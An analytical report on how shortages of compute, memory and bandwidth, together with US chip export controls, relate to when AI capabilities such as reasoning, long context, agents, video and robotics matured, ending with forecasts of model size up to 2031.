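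Claude Code ran short of capacity. From 13 to 28 March 2026, Anthropic doubled off-peak limits to try to move demand to quieter hours (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Late that month, it made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Some heavy users exhausted a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

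The peak-hour restriction lasted about six weeks. Anthropic lifted it on 6 May 2026, after renting all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the new capacity at over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Each chip added compute, memory and bandwidth together, so the recovery doesn't show which of them Anthropic had lacked.

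Memory prices are more informative. A standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue from DRAM, which includes both ordinary memory and HBM, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4%.

HBM's share of that revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint Research attributes that growth to agents, which need general-purpose servers to run their tools. But HBM's share also fell partly because its prices adjust slowly. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) reports that suppliers set HBM prices once a year, and forecasts that they will be several times higher in 2027.

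Scientific American reported that four million developers a week were using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by spring, even though this shortage should have held back agents, which depend heavily on memory. Phone and PC shipments, by contrast, fell about 20%. AI companies could pay more for ordinary memory than phone and PC makers could, so other industries bore much of the shortage. Robots that run their own models onboard may also be affected, since they need the same low-power memory as phones.

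The shortage also shows how slowly supply responds to price. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). He has an interest in persuading customers to buy early, but new memory factories take years to build. High prices may eventually close a gap between the growth rates of two inputs, but the gap can last long enough to affect a two- or three-year forecast.

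Shortages can also change chip designs. TrendForce reports that Nvidia is considering 8-layer HBM stacks for Rubin Ultra instead of the planned 12-layer stacks. If the density per layer stayed the same, each stack would hold a third less data, and the chip could serve fewer agents than the original design.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video generator. It shut down the app on 26 April and scheduled the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned growing demand for compute in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

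Video generation uses hardware very differently than agents do. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) ran seven open video models on an H100 and analysed one, WAN2.1, in detail. Its main operations become compute-bound at a few hundred tokens, and a five-second clip contains about 76,000 by the paper's formula. The larger version of WAN2.1 took 31 minutes to make such a clip.

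A chip that makes video therefore leaves much of its memory bandwidth idle. A company short of bandwidth could get more out of the same chip by running agents on it, and this might explain OpenAI's choice. OpenAI hasn't published Sora's full design, but a diffusion model of any size would probably use a chip similarly.

The timing is harder to explain by hardware, because the chips were no less suited to video on 24 March than they had been on 12 March. On the earlier date, OpenAI was still adding longer clips and higher resolution to Sora's API, according to TechInformed (2026).

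But Sora was doing badly as a business. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that the app cost a million dollars a day and that its users fell from about one million to 500,000. Each remaining user therefore cost about $2 a day, or $60 a month, three times the price of a basic ChatGPT subscription. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI wanted the chips for Codex and its business products because it was under pressure to catch up with Anthropic.

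Sora used a modest amount of hardware by industry standards. If the whole million dollars a day went on chips at $2.50 an hour each, Sora was using about 17,000 of them, less than a tenth of what Anthropic rented from SpaceX. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, summarises the same Wall Street Journal report and concludes that OpenAI cared more about freeing compute than about saving money. The two motives are hard to separate, because using a scarce chip for one product means giving up what it could have earned elsewhere.

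In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman gave another reason. He said that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Sora belonged to a "different branch of the tech tree" and needed its own research, whereas image generation used the GPT architecture, so OpenAI kept it. Image generation was also very popular, and if it produces images token by token, it uses hardware much as text generation does. OpenAI's decision to keep it is therefore compatible with all three explanations.

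Google and ByteDance kept their video generators, which counts against hardware fit as the main cause. To explain why they kept them, Fudan University points to Google's in-house chips and ByteDance's ability to distribute video through TikTok. Industry sources quoted in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) said that Sora had also fallen behind competing models. The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's decision to end Sora is that coding was more valuable to the company, and the cost of a separate line of research was a further reason.

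OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, which delayed its own progress on video indefinitely. Other companies still sold video generation, and there is no sign of an industry-wide delay. During a memory shortage, OpenAI gave up a capability that mainly needs compute and put more into one that needs a lot of memory. If input scarcity alone had driven the decision, we would expect the opposite.

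### US limits on chips for China

American export rules usually measure a chip's compute as total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | Restricted input | Threshold | What companies could still sell |
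|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Compute combined with fast links | TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | H800, with the H100's compute and memory but links of 400 GB/s instead of 900 |
| October 2023 | Compute | TPP of 4,800, or less for chips with high compute per unit of area | H20, with a TPP of 2,368, bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s and links of 900 GB/s |
| December 2024 | HBM sold separately | Bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre | HBM already packaged with a permitted chip |
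| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and links | Licence required for the H20 | Weaker chips, and the H20 again under licence from that summer |
| January 2026 | Compute and memory bandwidth | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | H200 and AMD's MI325X, under licence |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls. Officials had previously refused licences for chips like the H200 by default. The rule lets them consider each application individually if the exporter meets several conditions. For example, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of its US shipments, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Exporters must declare memory capacity and link speed, but the rule sets no limit on either.

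Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X, just under the limit. Nvidia's GB200 would exceed the limits on both TPP and bandwidth, at about 40,000 and 8,000 GB/s respectively.

These rules changed the chips' ratio of compute to memory bandwidth as well as their quality. The H20 performs up to 37 operations for each byte it moves, compared with 295 for the H100. It has 15% of the H100's compute but 19% more bandwidth, so it should generate text for a few users slightly faster but take nearly seven times as long to make a video. If inputs determine the order in which capabilities arrive, the 2023 rule should have slowed training and video generation in China but had little effect on agents that reuse a long cache. The 2024 rule should later have limited long-context use and agents on Chinese-made chips, because their designers needed to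 buy HBM.

### What Chinese developers built under the limits

DeepSeek released V2, the first model with MLA's compressed cache, in May 2024. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93% less cache than the company's previous large model and could generate text at up to 5.8 times the rate. Export controls do not obviously explain this design, because it saved memory and bandwidth, which the controls had not restricted. The H800s used to train V2 had as much of both as the H100. DeepSeek may have wanted to use fewer chips overall, since a smaller cache lets each chip serve more users, or simply to cut its prices.

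The design of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, more clearly reflects the slow links between chips. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s and designed the router to send each token to experts on at most four servers. It also overlapped computation with communication and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. Most of the matrix multiplications used 8-bit numbers, which doubled the chip's peak compute and reduced memory traffic. American developers could use the same techniques, but they had less need for the ones that worked around slow links.

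Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months. Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours on unrestricted H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that V3 matched or beat on most tests. Slow links between chips therefore required engineering effort from DeepSeek but didn't prevent it from training a competitive model. They would matter more in a run that needed many more chips.

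DeepSeek's sparse attention of September 2025 fits the limits on compute better than MLA fits the limits on links between chips. In V3.2-Exp, a small component scores the earlier tokens, and the model then attends only to the 2,048 most relevant ones. This greatly reduces the arithmetic needed to read a long text, and arithmetic is where an H20 is weakest. DeepSeek also cut its API prices by more than half. But scarcity is again not the only possible motive, because processing long contexts with less computation is useful on any chip.

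Huawei compensated for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, announced in April 2025, links 384 chips in a single scale-up domain. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had about twice the memory bandwidth of a rack of 72 GB200s and used nearly four times the power. Using more power to make up for weaker chips was reasonable because China could expand its electricity supply more easily than it could produce advanced chips. The HBM rule threatened this approach more directly, although stockpiles of foreign HBM softened the effect at first.

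### The Chinese lag by ability

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Bogaart and colleagues report that since January 2026 these models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, slightly more than in October 2025. Epoch AI's other figures suggest a longer lag. The average gap is 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026.

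An average can't show whether the controls delayed some abilities more than others. The next table compares particular milestones.

| Milestone | American model | Chinese model | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, first release | OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Million-token context, first shown | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | 11 months |
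| Agents, 50% time horizon of about 54 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Image input, first release | GPT-4 in ChatGPT, September 2023 | Qwen-VL, August 2023 | None |
| Video generation, first release | Sora, December 2024 | Kling, June 2024 | None |

The longest delays in the table are in long context and agents, as we'd expect if memory were the bottleneck, but the long-context figure depends almost entirely on Google. OpenAI didn't offer a million tokens until April 2025, three months after the Chinese company MiniMax. By spring 2026 the leading American models accepted a million tokens and Kimi K2.6 accepted 256,000, but Kimi K3 has since matched the American models, at least in its advertised limit.

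The lag in agents is more persuasive. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, estimated Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at 54 minutes, with an interval of 25 to 100 minutes. The nine-month lag in agents is at least twice the overall lag that Epoch AI measured around that time, but the interval is wide enough that the true lag could be several months shorter or longer. METR also ran the model through an outside provider, which may have lowered its score.

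Even if the lag is real, memory is only one possible cause. Chinese developers bought H20s with plenty of memory bandwidth in 2024 and early 2025, when they would have needed it to practise agent tasks, but they had less total compute for reinforcement learning and fewer professional users whose work could reveal an agent's mistakes. Many also trained their models on answers written by American models. Such answers can teach knowledge and mathematics efficiently, but are probably less helpful for tasks with hundreds of steps.

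The prediction fails most clearly for video. The October 2023 rule cut compute per chip by 85%, and video needs compute more than anything else. Eight months later the Chinese company Kuaishou released Kling, half a year before customers could use Sora. Delavande and colleagues report that by September 2025 Alibaba's WAN2.1 was the most downloaded text-to-video model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Kuaishou runs one of China's largest short-video apps, so plentiful data and a ready market may have mattered more than the missing compute.

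Chinese models were cheaper. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Part of the difference comes from profit margins and Kimi's probably smaller size, so it doesn't measure efficiency alone. Still, Chinese developers made agent work affordable for some customers, even though their best agents were less capable.

The export rules are an imperfect test of how a chip shortage affects AI development, because they did not cut off supply suddenly or completely. They applied only to new purchases, so companies kept the chips they already had and could also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Developers expected further limits and stockpiled chips. Any delay the rules caused might therefore be shorter than the delay from a sudden, complete cut, or might appear only years later.

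Sales of the H200 to China could provide a better test. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20, but that figure covers only compute, while bandwidth is 20% higher and memory is 47% larger. If hardware sets the pace, a large supply of H200s should speed up Chinese training and video generation far more than it lowers the cost of running agents.

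## The order in which abilities matured, 2020 to 2026

If inputs determine the order, image input and video generation should have become practical first, then agents, and robot control last. The table gives the dates for seven abilities. Developers keep some models private for safety reasons, so an ability may have been achieved before its first public demonstration.

| Ability | First shown | Reliable | Affordable at scale |
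|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | January 2022 by prompting, September 2024 by training (OpenAI's o1-preview) | April 2025 (over 90% on the AIME, a school mathematics competition) | Early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini) |
| Image and audio input | April 2022 (DeepMind's Flamingo, images only) | No agreed test | May 2024 (GPT-4o, free in ChatGPT) |
| Video generation | September 2022 (Meta's Make-A-Video) | No agreed test | Unclear: on sale since 2024, but Sora lost money |
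| Robot control | December 2022 (Google's RT-1) | Only in narrow settings | No date for general-purpose robots |
| Long context (about a million tokens) | February 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | June 2025 (80% accuracy up to 877,000 tokens) | First half of 2026 |
| Long-running agents (one-hour tasks) | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50% success) | Not on companies' own work by September 2026 | Spring 2026 for coding |
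| Parallel agent teams | June 2025 (Anthropic's research system) | No agreed test | Unclear |

The order depends on whether abilities are dated by when they were first demonstrated or by when they became affordable. Robots carried out instructions worded like everyday speech before any model could read a million tokens, but robots come last when abilities are ordered by affordability.

A robot's success rate also means little unless the setting is given. Google spent 17 months recording 130,000 examples on 13 robots to train RT-1. The model succeeded on 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones, in kitchens much like those in the recordings. Self-driving cars have also succeeded in limited settings. Waymo has carried passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020, after years of collecting data on the road.

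### Context windows and usable length

In May 2023 Google's PaLM 2-M accepted 8,000 tokens. Claude 2 accepted 100,000 that July, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million in May 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025.

A model may accept a long text without being able to use it. Epoch AI therefore also measured the input length at which models still answer 80% of questions correctly on two benchmarks. Llama 4 Scout, which advertises 10 million tokens, fell below 80% after 464. The record rose from about 6,900 tokens in September 2024 to 877,000 in June 2025, a factor of 128. (Epoch AI puts the growth at over 250-fold, probably because it fitted a trend.)

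These lengths depend heavily on the test. AI Central's *The million token models* reports that Scout's recall gets worse past a million tokens, rather than past 464 tokens. They also vary between versions of the same model. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 123,000 tokens, April's reached 14,000, May's 26,000 and June's 877,000. All four had the same million-token window.

Reasoning seems to help models handle longer inputs. In Epoch AI's data, three Claude models kept 80% accuracy on inputs four to five times as long in runs labelled "8k", which apparently allowed 8,000 tokens of reasoning, as in their other runs. The context window and weights were the same, so the gain came from method and extra inference.

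Advertised windows then stopped growing. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* notes that Google's largest window shrank to one million tokens and that GPT-5.2 had a smaller window than the older GPT-4.1. It attributes the slowdown to limits of the transformer, the standard design for language models, and to the lower cost of short contexts. Other developers caught up, and by June 2026 thirteen models accepted at least a million tokens, according to MorphLLM's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*. Filling the window cost between $0.14 and $10.

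A million-token context window became affordable in 2026, but models that used long texts reliably still cost more. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.3% on MRCR, a test of recall from long conversations, while GPT-5.5, at five times the price, scored 81.5%. On professional and agent tasks, Luna won 7 of 10 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

### METR's time horizons

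METR gives agents software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that skilled people have also attempted. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its next estimate put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. The latest figure is 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could finish tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a work week, so the horizon grew nearly 50-fold in under two years.

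The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and in May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer tasks to address this.

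A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since horizons kept doubling at least as fast beyond 30 minutes, the models' ability must have improved faster than the plot of time horizons suggests.

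Measurements from companies' own work give much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's work and 9 for Google's. When Naam matched the models, the gap narrowed to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. METR itself found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

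### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The best score was 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 132 in May 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 174 in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169), as Bogaart and colleagues report. The gains over these successive intervals of 14 or 15 months were 6, 18 and 24 points.

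Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the growth rate rose by 90%, and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. It links both accelerations to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. April 2024 is five months before the release of o1-preview, so either the estimate is slightly early or something else also contributed.

Hardware progress matches the timing of the acceleration less well. Frontier training compute grew at a steady rate throughout, and in Epoch AI's data, chip performance per dollar improved quickly only with Blackwell, after the acceleration had begun.

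The acceleration was also uneven. Epoch AI found it in three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It found no acceleration in WeirdML V2, a machine learning test without external tools, but that test has only a year of earlier data, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

Progress may have accelerated again. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the change to AI doing AI research. That would be a change of method, though it uses a lot of inference.

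### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

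The agents worked for up to 880,000 hours in total, as much as a single agent could do in about 100 years of running continuously, so total inference mattered as well as skill. Parallel search is especially useful in mathematics because one correct proof is enough and a program can check it.

It is less certain how much of the result came from the search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from people, the agents had much less to search for.

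By the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6, about three GB200 racks could run 10,000 coding agents at once. OpenAI's model is probably larger and its contexts longer, but even a hundred times as many racks would be only about 1% of those sold by the end of 2025. A shortage of memory therefore probably didn't delay this result. Earlier models weren't skilled enough to make 10,000 attempts worthwhile.

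### Price per token and price per finished task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked list prices for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. For a given level of capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with an interval of 10% to 59%. This happened because developers released better models at similar prices; they hardly cut the prices of existing models. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini accounted for nearly half of a large fall in February 2025, so the table dates affordable reasoning to early 2025.

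The whole decline came in 2025. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, although the uncertainty is large. The pause coincides with the shortage of chips and memory, but Zhu did not test for a connection.

The price of a finished task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. If the price per token falls 40% in a year and the number of tokens rises by two-thirds, the task costs the same as before. Zhu's data are consistent with a fall, a rise or no change in the price per task. The central estimates range from a 38% annual fall to a more than twofold rise, and every interval includes no change. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in mid-2026, so the data don't show changes in a model's token use over time. Zhu withdrew an earlier version's finding that the price per task had fallen.

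Epoch AI estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score falls about 13-fold a year. This doesn't measure what customers spend, since they can spend more on new tasks even as old ones become very cheap. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reported an average cost of $10.80 per attempt at a long computing task in July 2026. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reported $48.40 in October, with about the same running time. Both the tasks and the models had changed, so the increase isn't a price trend, but the figures show what customers at the frontier pay.

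Failures account for most of this cost. In the October benchmark, at least 83% of every model's budget went to tasks it never solved. For GPT-6 Astra, the average solved task cost $101 and the average unsolved one $664. Including failures, each solution cost $838, which implies that the model solved about 47% of tasks. Raising that to 60%, with the same spending per attempt, would cut the cost of a solution by about a third without any change in token prices.

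AI models can attempt short office tasks much more cheaply, but they still often fail. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32% of everyday digital tasks at $0.10 per attempt, and the best models completed 55%.

### Comparing the dates with the predicted bottlenecks

The earlier calculations didn't cover reasoning, but Ma and Patterson's list of strained inputs puts it with long context, as limited by memory.

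| Ability | Prediction | What happened | Result | Main source of the first advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and audio input | Early | Free to the public by May 2024 | Hit | Method |
| Video generation | Early | On sale before one-hour agents, but with doubtful finances | Unclear | Method and compute |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Late | Affordable within five months of o1-preview | Miss | Method |
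| Long context | At the pace of compute and memory | Grew 30-fold a year | Miss | Method, perhaps with larger chip groups |
| Long-running agents | After image input and video | One-hour tasks in 2025, week-long tasks in 2026 | Hit | Method |
| Parallel agent teams | After image input and video | Appeared within months of capable single agents | Unclear | Method |
| Robot control | Last | Still narrow | Hit | Data and method |

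That makes three hits, two misses and two unclear cases. The misses are more informative. Context windows grew 250-fold between May 2023 and May 2024, while no hardware input grew more than a few-fold. Hardware may still explain why Google led. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on TPU v4 chips, which it could link in groups of up to 4,096, while Nvidia's scale-up domains had eight chips. But Google had been using TPU v4 chips for years, so they can't explain why context windows grew when they did. Much longer contexts may be different, since Epoch AI expects contexts of 10 billion tokens to require a lot of progress in both hardware and algorithms.

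Hardware advances contributed even less to reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview before Nvidia's 72-chip racks were widely available, and DeepSeek built R1 from a model trained on H800s.

The correct prediction about long-running agents has some support beyond the dates. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that 90–94% of the tokens in coding runs were cached input. At Kimi K3's prices, cached input and output together made up 80–88% of the bill, and both mainly need memory bandwidth. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) instead found that input drives the cost, perhaps because discounts for cached text differ. In either case, agents strain the resources that the calculations predicted.

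Hardware therefore explains the cost of running agents better than it explains when they first worked. New methods came before nearly every first demonstration in the table, while the 72-chip racks and larger memories made agents cheaper to run after those demonstrations.

### Rival explanations

Models are easier to train on tasks where a program can check the result. This explains the rapid progress in reasoning, and probably in usable context length, since a test can plant a detail in a text and check whether the model finds it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models kept improving on checkable tasks but did worse at judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The ease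 of checking explains this difference, but hardware can't, because both kinds of task run on the same chips and use memory in much the same way. Video is the main exception, because it arrived early even though no program can check whether a clip is good.

**Plentiful data.** Image input and video arrived early and had abundant images and film to train on, while long tasks and robotics arrived late and had little training data. In a direct test, Google's RT-2 (2023) added web images and text to RT-1's robot recordings, and success in unfamiliar situations rose from RT-1's 32% to 62%. Reasoning doesn't fit the pattern, because written-out solutions to hard problems were scarce, so developers had models generate them.

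Demand from paying customers helps explain why companies put so many chips into coding agents and why OpenAI closed Sora. It explains little about first demonstrations, which often come from research groups that have no product to sell. A robot that could do housework would have an enormous market, but that demand hasn't made one arrive sooner.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for far longer than reasoning. The observation holds for robots, but affordable image input arrived before models trained to reason. Perception has matured sooner than movement, for which there is much less data.

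The next table scores each explanation on the same seven abilities. A hit means the ability arrived roughly when the explanation suggests, and a dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Ability | Scarce inputs | Checkable success | Plentiful data | Paying customers | Moravec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and audio input | Hit | Unclear | Hit | – | Miss |
| Video generation | Unclear | Miss | Hit | Unclear | Miss |
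| Step-by-step reasoning | Miss | Hit | Miss | – | Unclear |
| Long context | Miss | Hit | Unclear | – | – |
| Long-running agents | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit | – |
| Parallel agent teams | Unclear | Hit | Unclear | – | – |
| Robot control | Hit | Unclear | Hit | Miss | Hit |

Checkable success and plentiful data each have four hits and one miss, slightly better than scarce inputs. A difference of one hit means little with only seven abilities and outcomes that were known before the scoring. Plentiful data also easily explains two of the three hits for scarce inputs. The robot prediction was itself about data, and without it the hardware inputs have two hits and two misses.

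Checkable success and plentiful data together account for all seven abilities, since both give a model something to learn from. But a combined explanation can fit each case in two ways, which makes the fit weaker evidence. Judgment-heavy work would be a better test because it has many human examples but few reliable checks. If models catch up on such work once developers build good automatic graders, with no large change in hardware or human data, checking was the bottleneck. If they catch up only when memory becomes cheap enough for much longer contexts, the case for scarce hardware as the bottleneck will be stronger than these dates suggest.

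## Forecasts of the order made in advance

Forecasts made in advance are a stricter test of whether inputs determine the order in which capabilities arrive, because anyone can fit an explanation to dates that are already known. The most detailed hardware-based forecast comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong. He predicts the size of models, which matters for the order because a model too large to run quickly is expensive to serve and slow to train on long tasks.

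### Nesov's memory argument

By April 2025 Nesov was arguing that Nvidia's eight-chip servers were too small for the models that companies could then afford to train. The mismatch was worst for reasoning models, which might write 50,000 tokens while keeping 100,000 in the cache. He quantified the argument in 2026.

Decoding is efficient only when each read of the weights serves many users, so the weights should fill no more than about half the memory and leave the rest for the users' caches. A GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 7 for weights. At half a byte per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 14 trillion parameters.

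A larger model has to span several racks, each holding some of the layers, and every token passes through the racks in turn. If reading one rack's full memory takes time *T*, a pass through *N* racks takes (*N* + 1)*T*/2. Reading the weights takes *NT*/2 of this, and reading the caches takes only *T*/2 because each rack handles one *N*th of the users at a time.

Nesov assumes that users want 80 tokens per second and that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. Reading a GB200 rack's memory takes 24 milliseconds, which allows a model with 27 trillion parameters spread across two racks. Reading a Rubin rack's memory takes 13 milliseconds, which allows 83 trillion parameters across four racks. Two H100 servers allow only 1.3 trillion parameters.

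The same delay affects reinforcement learning. If a model generates its attempts slowly, the developer can fit fewer updates into the months available.

Model size should therefore jump once companies have installed a new kind of rack in large numbers, a year or more after the first one runs. For example, Microsoft had a GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI's first model trained even partly on such racks, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025 (Lockwood 2026, *GTC 2026 recap*).

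Although the argument is about memory, its formula depends more on bandwidth. If a rack has *M* bytes of memory and a bandwidth of *B* bytes per second, the largest model has roughly 0.075*B* − *M* parameters. More memory at the same bandwidth lowers the limit, because each pass takes longer. The GB300 rack has more memory than the GB200 rack, so its limit is 20 trillion parameters rather than 27 trillion. The calculation favors Pope's view that the newer racks mattered more for their bandwidth over Patel's view that they mattered more for their capacity.

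### Predicted sizes to 2031

The racks set only an upper limit on model size. Nesov estimates the best size from the training compute a leading company will have and the ratio of total to active parameters, which he puts at 8 until 2027 and 30 from 2028.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Best size for that compute (trillion parameters) | Most the hardware can serve (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
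| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 | 27, where GB200 racks were available |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 | 20–27 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 790 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 | 2,900, on 2030 hardware |

By these figures, serving hardware limited model size in 2024, and for longer at companies still waiting for racks. After that, training compute is the limit. The clearest remaining test will come in 2028, when predicted size rises eightfold. Active parameters only double that year, and the rest of the increase comes from a higher ratio of total to active parameters, which Nvidia's Rubin Ultra racks should make practical.

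Scarce text also makes the predicted models larger. In *Slowdown After 2028*, an earlier essay, Nesov calculated that a 2026 model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP could need 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in the unfiltered web archive Common Crawl. The newer forecast assumes 200 trillion distinct tokens, with repeated text and extra parameters making up for the shortfall. By 2031, the predicted model trains on its text about four times and has four times as many active parameters as it would with unlimited data.

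### The DeepSeek objection

A reader on LessWrong objected that DeepSeek had already served a large model without a large scale-up domain. DeepSeek-V3's technical report describes a decode system of 320 chips in 40 servers. If these were H800s, together they had 25.6 terabytes of memory, nearly 40 times what the model's weights need. DeepSeek spread the experts across the servers so that the servers could read the weights in parallel.

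LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes using the same approach on 12 servers with eight H100s each. With 2,000-token inputs, each server processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second.

Nesov replied that he had never claimed a hard limit. Spreading experts over dozens of servers is economical for DeepSeek-V3, but it costs more than staying inside one domain. The extra cost should be larger for a model with 15 times the total parameters and 30 times the active ones, roughly the size he expects for 2026, because more data per token has to cross the slow links. Doubling a model's size makes it only somewhat better, but he reckons it could triple the cost if the model no longer fits the hardware well.

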